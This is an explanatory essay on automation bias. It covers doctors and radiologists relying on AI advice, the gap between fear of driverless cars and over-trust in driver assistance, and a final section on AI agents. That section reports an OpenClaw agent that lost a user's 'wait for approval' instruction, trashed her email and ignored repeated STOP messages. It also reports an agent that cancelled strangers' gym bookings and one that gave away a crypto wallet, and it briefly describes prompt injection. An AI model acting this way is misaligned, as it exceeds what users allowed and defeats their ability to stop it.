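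Comparing the result with a single figure for unaided accuracy can be misleading, because the cases an AI gets wrong are often hard for people too. Working alone, the physicians in the CORA study were right 73 percent of the time on questions that CORA got right, but only 52 percent of the time on those it got wrong, so wrong advice had fewer correct answers to change. Given this difference, CORA would have to be right only about 53 percent of the time for the physicians to do as well with its advice as without it. Using their overall unaided average of 70.8 percent instead gives 66 percent. Both estimates assume that the physicians would trust a much less accurate system just as much, which they might not do if they noticed its errors.

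But clinicians seldom know *a*. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against more than 38,000 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88 percent of its alerts were false, according to Sánchez. A doctor who sees one alert at a time has no good way to discover these error rates, so the hospital has to measure them, preferably on its own patients.

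### The Swedish screening trial

Most Americans polled by Quinnipiac said they would want both an AI and a person to read their medical scans. The radiologists in Dratsch's study worked in roughly this way and did badly whenever the AI's suggestion was wrong. But the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, which also combined an AI with human readers, had good results.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 Swedish women to have their routine mammograms read with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard practice in Europe. With AI, a system called Transpara first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that one radiologist then read the mammograms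 that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas.

The trial let the AI decide how many radiologists should read a mammogram, but at least one read every mammogram, and only radiologists decided whether to call a woman back for more tests. They knew the AI's score when they started, but they read each mammogram before turning on the AI's marks. They could refer difficult cases to a meeting where two radiologists decided together. Only radiologists with more than two years of experience could read alone.

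The researchers expected the scores to influence the radiologists and designed the trial "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They reasoned that low scores would lead radiologists to call back fewer healthy women, and high scores would lead them to miss fewer cancers. The scores were accurate enough to justify this influence. In an interim analysis of 80,000 women, screening found cancer in one in 14 mammograms that scored 10, but in only about one in 5,000 that scored 1 to 7.

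The radiologists also used their own judgment. Their instructions were to call back every woman whose score was in the top 1 percent, apart from obvious false alarms. In the interim analysis, they called back 189 of these 490 women and cleared the other 301. Of the 189, 136 had cancer.

In the full trial, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and radiologists had 44 percent fewer readings to do. But finding more cancers doesn't by itself show that screening has improved, because some tumours would never have harmed anyone. The main measure was the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last screening.

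*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the final results in January. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 without it. Sensitivity was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without. In both groups, 98.5 percent of women without cancer correctly got the all-clear. Reporting sensitivity separately from this last figure matters because cancer is so rare in screening that a radiologist who cleared every woman would be right about 99 percent of the time.

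Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* described the results as "Fewer missed cancer cases", because there were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. That difference could easily be due to chance. The plausible range is from 35 percent fewer interval cancers with AI to 18 percent more. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept up to 20 percent more, so the trial met its goal of showing that AI-supported screening was not much worse. The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger, though detecting extra harmless tumours would also raise sensitivity. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

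MASAI also used one AI system at one Swedish centre, where 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years of breast imaging experience. Judging by Dratsch's results, a clinic with mostly junior radiologists might do worse. But results from elsewhere are encouraging. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* describes a German study of 463,094 women in which screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it, while about the same share of women were called back. That study did not assign women at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

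The formula suggests how the British eye-tracking study and MASAI can both be right, though they seem to contradict each other. Suppose radiologists always lose 32 points of sensitivity on cancers the AI misses, as the British readers did. The British researchers deliberately chose cases in which the AI missed 14 of 40 cancers, so readers would have to gain about 17 points on the cancers it marked to break even. If the AI missed only one cancer in ten, a gain of less than 4 points would be enough.

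### Doctors who use good advice badly

In MASAI, AI helped with a narrow task, and a radiologist could check its answer by looking at the image. Sánchez suggests that a chatbot's diagnosis is less useful because checking it takes much the same reasoning as making it. The evidence is a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

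In that trial, the physicians would have scored higher if they had handed in GPT-4's answers unchanged. They may have asked it poor questions or dismissed good suggestions that clashed with their first impression, but Goh and colleagues did not test either explanation. Ignoring correct advice lowers *c* and can prevent as many correct diagnoses as following wrong advice does.

Sánchez calls this the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, but a later one had a better result. Everett, Bunning and Chen, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested a customised version of GPT-4 with 70 clinicians. The clinician and the AI each assessed the case, then the AI summarised where they agreed and disagreed. Accuracy was 85 percent when the AI went first and 82 percent when the clinician did, compared with 75 percent for clinicians using ordinary resources. This is some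 evidence that chatbots can help with diagnosis. The way people and the AI exchange opinions may matter as much as the kind of task.

The models in these trials are well behind the ones available in late 2026. Newer models are probably right more often, which makes relying on them safer on average. But doctors may also rely on them more as they improve. Lång and colleagues warned that good trial results could lead radiologists to rely on AI too much over time.

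Prolonged use of AI could also weaken the skills that doctors need when it is wrong or unavailable. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who look for precancerous growths called adenomas during colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. When working without AI, these doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies in the three months before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4 percent in the three months after. The patients or the season may have differed between the two periods, so Sánchez counts this only as an early signal. In a randomised trial of 685 patients, however, AI assistance during colonoscopy raised the share with at least one detected adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 percent.

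There are few records of actual patients being harmed because doctors followed wrong AI advice. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part, according to a September 2026 opinion article that Sánchez cites. As with the lawyers, nobody knows how many errors went unnoticed.

### What reduces the bias, and what it costs

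Doctors who form their own judgment before they look at the AI's can still be misled by it. The physicians in the CORA study answered first every time, yet they gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where CORA wrongly contradicted it. Doctors often hear that they should answer first, and doing so at least gives them something to compare with the AI's answer. Doraiswamy and Benioff give this advice about an AI tool for brain scans that improved expert radiologists' detection but also raised false alarms.

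In Everett's trial, clinicians who went first did no better than those who saw the AI's opinion first. One reason may be that the AI copied their diagnoses. The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports that, in a sample of 58 cases, the AI's answer included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48 percent of the time when the clinician went first, compared with 3 percent when the AI went first. This happened even though the AI had instructions to reason independently. A second opinion that repeats the first can make a doctor more confident without adding any information. Hiding the doctor's answer from the AI until it has given its own would be an easy fix.

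When doctors judge a case before seeing the AI's answer, they also lose much of the time that AI might save, because they have to do the whole task and then consider that answer. In MASAI, radiologists still first read each mammogram without the AI's marks, but time was saved because most mammograms no longer needed a second radiologist.

Another suggestion is to show how likely the AI's output is to be correct. Dratsch recommended displaying the probability of each output and making users feel accountable for their decisions, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*. The British eye-tracking study, in which the AI gave each mark a score out of 100, hints that displaying probabilities might work. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy woman's mammogram that the AI had marked three times, with scores of 35 or less. Six of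 the ten readers raised a false alarm without the AI, but only two did with it, possibly because the low scores reassured them.

Scores on marks can't help when the AI fails to mark a cancer. The makers could set the AI to mark more areas, and the British researchers favoured reducing misses because readers seem able to dismiss false marks. But more marks take longer to review. The median reading time was 25 seconds for mammograms with no marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more, although mammograms with many marks may also have been harder to read.

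Explaining AI advice has had mixed results. In *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation*, Abbate, Penco and colleagues had six radiologists read 200 mammograms, some with deliberately misleading AI advice. Without an explanation, automation bias occurred in 36.1 percent of the misleading cases. When the AI highlighted the parts of the image behind its advice, this fell to about 17 percent. CORA's sources also served as explanations, but physicians gave up more right answers when a source seemed to support the wrong one. A radiologist may be able to see quickly that a highlighted area is harmless, while a medical passage on the right subject can look like proof even to someone who reads it.

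The most reliable way to keep an AI from influencing a doctor is to hide its answer until the doctor has finished. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, that did this by using AI as an independent third reader. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a joint meeting even if neither radiologist had found anything suspicious. The AI can therefore add a warning but can't lead a radiologist to drop one before the meeting. This gives up the main saving in MASAI, because two radiologists still read every mammogram and must also discuss the extra cases the AI flags.

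## Driverless cars that people fear and driver assistance they over-trust

A driver may have only a second or two to notice that a car's automation has missed something, while a radiologist can take another minute over a mammogram. Cars are also a useful test of the common claim because self-driving cars and cars that only assist the driver share the same roads. Most Americans say they are afraid of or uncomfortable with self-driving cars, yet many owners of cars with driver assistance treat them as self-driving.

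### Who is supposed to watch the road

Engineers sort vehicle automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car handles both steering and speed, but the driver must stay in control at all times, according to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026). Tesla's Autopilot, General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise are Level 2 systems, also called driver assistance or partial automation.

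A Level 4 car drives itself completely under some conditions, for example within certain parts of a city, and nobody in it has to pay attention. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs Level 4 taxis with no one at the wheel. A Level 5 car would drive itself anywhere at any time, but nobody sells one yet.

On a quiet motorway, a Level 2 car and a driverless taxi can feel the same because both steer and brake by themselves. But in a Level 2 car, the driver has to catch the system's mistakes, so looking away removes that safeguard. Passengers in a driverless taxi don't have that role, and can read a book without making the ride any more dangerous.

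### What drivers say they fear

AAA, the American motoring club, regularly surveys drivers about riding in self-driving vehicles. Its latest published survey on this appears to be the one it ran from 9 to 13 January 2025 with 888 drivers. Of these, 61 percent were afraid, 26 percent were unsure and 13 percent would trust the vehicle, according to *AAA*, a report by the local radio station KQAK. Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* adds that 74 percent had heard of robotaxis and 53 percent would not choose to ride in one. Telematics Wire's *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles* reports that fear rose from 55 percent in 2022 to 68 percent in 2023, then dipped to 66 percent in 2024. The 2025 survey had a margin of error of 4.4 points, so the latest fall, from 66 to 61 percent, could be due to chance.

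Newer polls with different questions had similar results. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 71 percent of people said they would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable in a driverless car (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*). When Gallup asked in October 2025 what mix of vehicles would make American roads safest, 58 percent chose all or mostly human drivers and 19 percent chose all or mostly driverless cars, compared with 47 and 28 percent in 2018 (James, *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest*). Confidence fell during the years when driverless taxis went from being rare to being a service people could use.

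Ignorance doesn't seem to be the main reason people fear driverless cars. The market research firm JD Power surveyed 2,898 vehicle owners in April 2026 for *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026). The share who could correctly identify full automation had risen from 43 percent in 2024 to 58 percent, but the firm's index of confidence in self-driving vehicles stayed at 39 out of 100. However, people who can identify full automation may still not know how often driverless cars crash.

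People's trust also depended on what they had to lose. In the same survey, 54 percent had high trust in a self-driving vehicle to pick up food, and 31 percent to transport children. Slovic's research on dread helps explain the general unease, since a passenger in a driverless car has no control over it. Three in four Americans want to be able to take over if something goes wrong, according to UT Austin's Center for Transportation Research.

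When the AAA Foundation asked drivers in 2025 about Level 5 cars, 80.6 percent were very or extremely concerned that the technology would malfunction, and 68.1 percent that someone would hack it. These fears have little to do with Skynet. The survey did not offer a car deliberately harming its passengers as an option, but malfunction is the obvious worry with a machine that carries people at speed.

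### What they trust instead

The AAA Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people each summer from 2019 to 2025, after showing them a video explaining the levels of driving automation. It analysed the answers of licensed drivers who felt they understood at least some of the video. These drivers trusted Level 2 more than any higher level to help avoid a crash. Over the period, trust in Level 2 grew and trust in Levels 4 and 5 declined.

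This survey asked about over-trust, which the main AI polls of 2026 did not. Forty-four percent of drivers in 2025 were very or extremely concerned that people might rely too much on Level 2 technology, almost as many as worried that it would malfunction (47.2 percent). So a large minority of drivers recognise the danger when asked about it. But concern about over-reliance had fallen since 2019, as had every other concern about Level 2.

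People don't trust every driver-assistance product. Molla (2025), in *As Tesla and Google's Waymo move forward with autonomous driving*, reports that in an August 2025 survey, about half of Americans thought Tesla's more ambitious Full Self-Driving, which also requires supervision, should be illegal.

The most direct evidence of over-trust comes from a survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is funded by American car insurers. *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) covers about 600 people who regularly used one of three Level 2 systems. Fifty-three percent of Super Cruise users, 42 percent of Autopilot users and 12 percent of users of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist said they were comfortable treating their vehicles as fully self-driving. Many had to take over suddenly when the system did something unexpected, sometimes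 while they were doing something they should not have been.

These owners had chosen to buy such cars and used the systems often, so they are weak evidence about the public that AAA surveyed. The people who fear driverless cars and the people who over-trust driver assistance may barely overlap. In AAA's 2023 survey, 68 percent were afraid of self-driving vehicles. Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* reports that 22 percent in the same survey expected systems with names like Autopilot or Pilot Assist to drive without supervision. These figures add up to only 90 percent, so it is possible that no one held both views.

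The IIHS survey of owners took place four years ago, and no newer one seems to have repeated its question. More recent evidence is less direct. Claims Journal's *Misuse of Driver-Assistance Systems Biggest Risk to Road Safety, Survey Finds* (2026) describes a survey whose respondents ranked misuse of driver assistance and distraction by in-car features as greater dangers than mechanical problems. The survey recorded their opinions, not how often drivers misuse these systems.

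### Why watching is harder than driving

A person who steers has to look at the road every few seconds to keep the car in its lane. Level 2 automation takes over the steering but leaves the driver responsible for noticing when the automation fails, even though the driver doesn't need to intervene for most of a trip.

People are poor at this sort of watching. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a clock-like dial for two hours and report the occasional double jump of its hand. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. A driver's attention may also fade over weeks, as trips without trouble make watching seem unnecessary. If a system needed the driver to take over once every 1,000 miles, someone who used it for 30 miles a day would go about a month between takeovers, long enough to form a habit of glancing at a phone. A more reliable system would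 give the driver even less practice at taking over.

In *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), IIHS describes a study that recorded people's everyday driving over a month with Volvo's Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system. With the system on, drivers were much more likely to check their phones, eat or do other things that occupied their eyes and hands than when they drove unassisted. Two of the three groups became more distracted in the second part of the month, while the third was highly distracted from the start.

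Fading attention could explain the first two groups but not the third, whose members may have misjudged the system from the beginning or welcomed the chance to do something else. The drivers also chose when to turn the system on. If they mostly used it on easy stretches of road, where they might have picked up a phone anyway, the comparison with unassisted driving exaggerates the automation's effect.

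An earlier IIHS field study, *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, included a Range Rover Evoque with adaptive cruise control, which controls the car's speed and following distance but not its steering. The Evoque's drivers were more likely to look at or pick up a phone with the system on, and more so as they got used to it, but they did not text more often.

Driver assistance systems remind drivers to pay attention. A companion study of Tesla's Autopilot had fourteen participants (Malay Mail, 2024). VT News' *Study: Partial Automation Raises Driver Distraction* reports that they triggered 3,858 alerts in 12,000 miles, or about one every three miles. An attentive driver can also trigger an alert, because the sensor in the steering wheel can miss a light grip. IIHS president David Harkey thought the drivers had learned from the system that paying attention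 means "nudging the steering wheel every few seconds", which a driver can do while reading a message.

Reminders may also come too late. IIHS tested how quickly different systems responded when a driver looked away and let go of the wheel. *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* reports that the Lexus system began its alerts after four seconds and an emergency slowdown after sixteen. Seven systems gave fewer than two types of alert within fifteen seconds, long enough for a car at 70 miles an hour to travel more than a quarter of a mile.

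Some designs let the driver share the steering. When the driver steers a little within the lane, Ford's and Nissan's systems stay on, while Tesla's and General Motors' stop steering. In *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, IIHS linked the shared approach to drivers keeping their hands on the wheel. The finding comes from a survey of owners, so careful drivers may simply have preferred those cars. In the 2022 survey, the vast majority of drivers who had received attention reminders found them helpful, though some also found them annoying.

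### The crash in Key Largo

The best-known lawsuit over this kind of reliance concerns a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour, according to Insurance Journal (2026), and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

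McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much and had believed the car would warn him and brake if something was in front of it. If so, he misjudged the risk and made an omission error, because he took the absence of a warning to mean that the road was clear. Fatigue explains little here, since he looked away to reach for a dropped phone. But people do that in ordinary cars too, so he might have looked away even without Autopilot.

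In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible and McGee responsible for the rest. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) breaks down what Tesla has to pay:

| Award against Tesla | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation to Benavides' estate | $19.5 million |
| Compensation to Angulo | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million |

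The compensation covers Tesla's one-third share of the harm. The punitive damages, which are meant to punish a company and deter others, make up more than four-fifths of the total.

Tesla argued that McGee caused the crash. He was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrides the system's control of speed, and he was not looking at the road. Tesla's lawyers told the court that the verdict "defies common sense" and that carmakers are not liable for reckless drivers, according to Gadget Review's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243M Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash Case*.

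A more recent crash shows that this defence can be right about a particular driver. A Tesla crashed into a family's home in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, and federal investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot (Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). Autopilot's involvement in a crash does not by itself show that over-trust caused it.

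The plaintiffs accepted that McGee was at fault but argued that Tesla had encouraged his mistake. Their lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, said the choice of the word Autopilot showed a willingness to mislead people, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*. The plaintiffs also cited Elon Musk's public claims about the system. Their other main argument was that Tesla had designed Autopilot for motorways with controlled entrances and exits, yet let drivers use it elsewhere, including on roads like the one in Key Largo, which ended at an intersection. Restricting Autopilot to those motorways would have protected Benavides and Angulo even if the driver misunderstood the system.

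Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, rejecting Tesla's argument that the jury should not have heard Musk's statements. Electrek (2026) agreed with her on that point. Tesla then appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, where the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending.

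Several groups supported Tesla in briefs filed on 9 July 2026. The Chamber and its allies objected to a legal duty to adopt car features that are not standard in the industry. Such a duty would cover the kind of limits the plaintiffs wanted. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million.

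### How much the name matters

Some evidence supports the plaintiffs' argument about names. *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* reports an IIHS survey that asked more than 2,000 drivers about the names of five Level 2 systems. Autopilot, more than the other names, suggested that drivers could look away from the road and think about other things.

The survey of owners complicates this, because Super Cruise users were even more comfortable than Autopilot users with treating their cars as self-driving. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel for long periods, and its television advertisements showed them clapping along to a song. Super Cruise owners were mostly men over 50, while Nissan's included about as many women as men. Because the three systems differ in name, design, advertising and customers, nobody can say how much of the gap between 12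 and 53 percent the name explains. An experiment could give randomly chosen drivers the same car with different names for its system, then record where they look.

Courts have not settled the matter either. In a class action over its "self-driving" advertising, Tesla has been arguing that there is no proof every buyer saw the statement in question (Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*). Another case arose from a crash in February 2023, when a Model S on Autopilot hit a fire truck on a Californian motorway at about 70 miles an hour, killing the car's driver, Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez. The judge, Vince Chhabria, found the name "Autopilot" misleading and let a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation go ahead, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解* (2026). Tesla settled in September 2026 on confidential terms, so no jury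 decided whether the name had influenced Mendoza Martinez.

### Whether people fear the safer system

The best current evidence on driverless taxis also comes from IIHS. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. Per mile driven, Waymo's cars were involved in 68 percent fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police. They rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often and were rear-ended 40 percent less often.

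IIHS (2024) studied BMW and Nissan vehicles that had been on the road for years and found little evidence that partial automation made them safer. Harkey compared partial automation to power windows and heated seats, which are convenient but don't prevent crashes. The AAA Foundation, citing other research, is more hopeful that such systems can improve safety when drivers use them correctly.

Taken at face value, these results mean that Americans most trust a kind of automation with little proven safety benefit and fear one that has cut crashes by two-thirds. There are good reasons to be careful with this comparison, though some matter less than they seem to.

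Human drivers' crashes appear in police records, but companies must report even trivial bumps involving driverless cars to the federal government. Hughes (2026) notes in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* that the federal data is much harder to sort through. Teoh and his colleagues read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They put 22 percent of incidents involving Level 4 vehicles in the "yes" or "maybe" category. Waymo's advantage would disappear only if the true number of reportable crashes were about three times their count, or roughly two-thirds of all incidents, which seems unlikely. The method may even favour human drivers, since some never report crashes they should.

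A bigger problem is that Waymo's cars are new and well maintained, while the human average they are compared with includes old cars, drunk drivers and teenagers. A sober adult in a new car probably crashes less than that average, so taking a Waymo may reduce their risk by less than 68 percent. Waymo's cars may also use a different mix of roads from other cars in the same region. In its BMW and Nissan studies, IIHS instead looked at what partial automation added to particular models. No one appears to have compared Waymo and Level 2 cars on the same roads, and people use the two for different kinds of trips.

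Miles may also be the wrong unit, because driverless taxis travel empty part of the time. Jeffrey Tumlin, who used to run San Francisco's transport agency, makes this point about empty travel in Mass Transit, and he has long doubted reports that the taxis make streets safer. If a third of Waymo's miles were empty, its crash rate per mile with a passenger would be about half the human rate instead of a third. Police-reportable crashes also include many minor ones, so we can't infer from the 68 percent how many lives Waymo saves.

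Driverless cars can also fail in ways few people would. Waymo recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles after one drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio and ended up in a creek. The AAA Foundation suggests that news of robotaxis passing stopped school buses or driving through police scenes has added to public doubts. This fits Tversky and Kahneman's account of availability, because the news covers a robotaxi in a creek rather than thousands of uneventful rides.

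But the fear is partly reasonable. Pollsters ask about driverless cars in general, while Teoh and his colleagues stress that their results apply only to the vehicles they studied. A person in a city without Waymo has no particular reason to expect the first driverless car they meet to be as good as Waymo's. Most of the polls also came before the IIHS study, when less evidence was available.

People who have experienced driverless cars are less afraid of them. In Pew's survey, 40 percent of those who had ridden in one would be very or extremely comfortable doing so, compared with 5 percent of those who had not. Braver people are more likely to try one, so the ride may explain only part of the gap. Where Waymo operates, about 30 percent of parents would let their children ride in a robotaxi, compared with 12 percent elsewhere (InsideEVs).

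Uneventful trips probably make people more comfortable with both kinds of car. This does no harm in a driverless taxi, because its safety doesn't depend on the passenger's attention. But it makes drivers of Level 2 cars less likely to watch the road, and they may not realize they needed to until there is a parked vehicle in their way.

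## AI agents, an emptied inbox and permission prompts

In principle, an AI agent is easier to supervise than a car. A driver has to watch the road all the time, but an agent can stop and ask before it does anything risky, so its user needs to pay attention only when it asks. But in February 2026 an agent that Summer Yue had told to wait for her approval deleted her email without asking. In August Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published figures suggesting that people who do get asked approve nearly everything, including commands that could do serious damage.

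### How Yue's instruction got lost

Yue's agent, OpenClaw, is free software that Peter Steinberger released in November 2025. It runs on the user's computer and takes instructions through chat apps. Its website advertises that it can organise inboxes, send email and check users in for flights. Krebs on Security (2026) notes that the agent is most useful when it has complete access to a person's digital life. Restricting its access therefore reduces what it can do for the user.

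Yue is a director of alignment at Meta, where she works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. For weeks she let OpenClaw sort a small "toy" inbox of unimportant mail, and it did well enough to gain her trust. Then she asked it to go through her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

An AI model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long job reaches that limit, an agent such as OpenClaw condenses the earlier text into a summary and continues, a process called compaction. According to Yue, her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and the summary left out her instruction to wait. The agent then announced that it would trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its list of mail to keep.

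Screenshots that Willison describes show her trying to stop the agent from her phone. At 6:00 pm she asked it what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". It kept going, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it, "like I was defusing a bomb", and shut down every process on the machine.

Accounts of the damage differ. In *Meta’s Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*, Landymore reports that the agent later told Yue it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* refers to thousands, and the AI Incident Database (2026), which collects reports of harm from AI, records only that the agent attempted to delete emails. The cause is also uncertain. Before the incident, Yue had removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the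 agent's files, but Windows Central quotes her as saying she might have missed something.

If compaction was the cause, the agent could have sorted a small inbox correctly for years without revealing the problem, because a small inbox never fills its memory. Yue misjudged the risk because she treated weeks of success with a small inbox as evidence that the agent could handle a larger one. Approval fatigue played no part, since the agent never showed her a prompt to approve.

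Her safeguard also depended on the agent remembering it. Yue had asked only for suggestions, so she could have given the agent permission to read her mail but not delete it. The agent then couldn't have deleted her mail even if it forgot the instruction. Afterwards the agent apologised and saved a new rule to show its plan and get approval before acting. A saved rule may last longer than a chat message, but it still works only if the agent follows it.

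Raghavan and Schneier (2026), in *AIs as Modern Genies*, point out that ordinary software usually fails by freezing or crashing, while AI agents increasingly fail by continuing to act in ways the user doesn't want. A crash would not have emptied Yue's inbox. They also describe an agent that got a user into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations. That user got what they asked for, so they had less reason than Yue to notice a problem.

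### The jokes about Yue

Elon Musk responded to Yue's post with a picture of a person handing a rifle to an ape and a remark about people giving OpenClaw control over their entire lives. Landymore compared the incident to a dumber version of science-fiction stories about letting AI control spaceships or nuclear weapons. One commenter on Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* (2026) proposed that it was time "to hand over weapons control to the bot". Another imitated HAL, the computer that refuses to open the pod bay doors in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

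Many Skynet jokes leave out the people who put the machine in charge, but several of these are about those people. In Musk's picture, the fool is the person holding out the rifle. The jokes may focus on people partly because Yue told the story herself and called it a "rookie mistake", whereas OpenAI's decisions before the July break-in became public over several weeks.

A joke about delegation can still keep people from examining their own habits if it makes the mistake seem like one person's stupidity. Several Slashdot readers called Yue incompetent, some said they would have fired her, and a few suspected a publicity stunt. 404 Media's headline, "Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her Inbox", played on her job title. Kate Crawford, a researcher at the University of Southern California, drew the opposite lesson at a technology conference in March. According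 to Ahmed, she argued that if Meta's head of AI safety has problems, everyone should ask how to delegate to such systems safely. Neither reaction shows how common the mistake is, because people share a story about a safety expert far more readily than one about an accountant.

Other readers advised precautions such as making a backup, testing on a copy of the account and giving the agent no more access than it needs. One asked whether anyone would give a human assistant the password to their inbox. Another replied that most assistants already have full control of their boss's mailbox, which may be why broad access seems normal to people who try an agent. But a human assistant will normally stop when told to, and is unlikely to forget an instruction because there is a lot of mail.

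Crawford also warned of "accountability laundering", in which a company avoids blame by saying that the algorithm did it. In this case, responsibility was divided. Yue chose the tool, gave it access and relied on a chat message to restrain it, but OpenClaw's design meant that it could lose an instruction to wait without warning the user.

### Control panels open to the internet

Many other people took risks with OpenClaw. Landymore mentions an OpenAI researcher who says he lost $450,000 when an agent he had given a cryptocurrency wallet sent all its tokens to a stranger who begged for money. Meta and other companies banned the software from work computers.

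Security researchers found a more widespread problem in how some people set up OpenClaw's control panel, which opens in a web browser. By default, only the computer running the agent can open the panel, and the documentation recommends an encrypted connection for access from elsewhere. Some people put their panels directly on the public internet instead. Jamieson O'Reilly, who tests companies' defences by trying to break in, found hundreds of them in a quick search. He said a stranger who gets into a badly configured panel could read the owner's passwords and months of private messages, and write to the owner's contacts in the owner's name.

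Larger scans produced very different totals:

| Date in 2026 | Company that did the scan | Exposed panels or installations |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 |
| Reported 9 February | SecurityScorecard | 28,663 |
| Reported 12 February | SecurityScorecard | more than 135,000 |
| 31 March | Censys | 63,070 |

The January count comes from Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported SecurityScorecard's lower figure. The higher figure came out on the same day as some much lower counts, so it more likely reflects a difference in method than the alarming growth Constantinescu (2026) saw in it in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*. longform.social considers both the 135,000 and the 63,070 methodologically sound, which would mean the two companies were counting different things.

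An exposed panel doesn't mean that anyone broke in, and most of the installations in the January count still required an access token, which works like a password, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw’s Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet*. SecurityScorecard was more worried and flagged 12,812 of the installations it found as open to attackers running their own commands. Nobody seems to know how many people had installed OpenClaw, so these counts can't show what share of users were careless. Counts of fake citations in court have the same limitation.

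Even a well-hidden panel leaves the agent open to prompt injection, where someone plants instructions in text the agent will read. Willison has warned that an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that has access to private information, reads material from strangers and can send messages out. An email assistant normally does all three. In *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (2026), Willison picked OpenClaw as the project most likely to cause a "Challenger disaster", a reference to the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986 after NASA had grown used to a fault that earlier flights had survived. Yue drew much the same false lesson from her weeks with the toy inbox, though with far less harm.

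### What a 97 percent approval rate means

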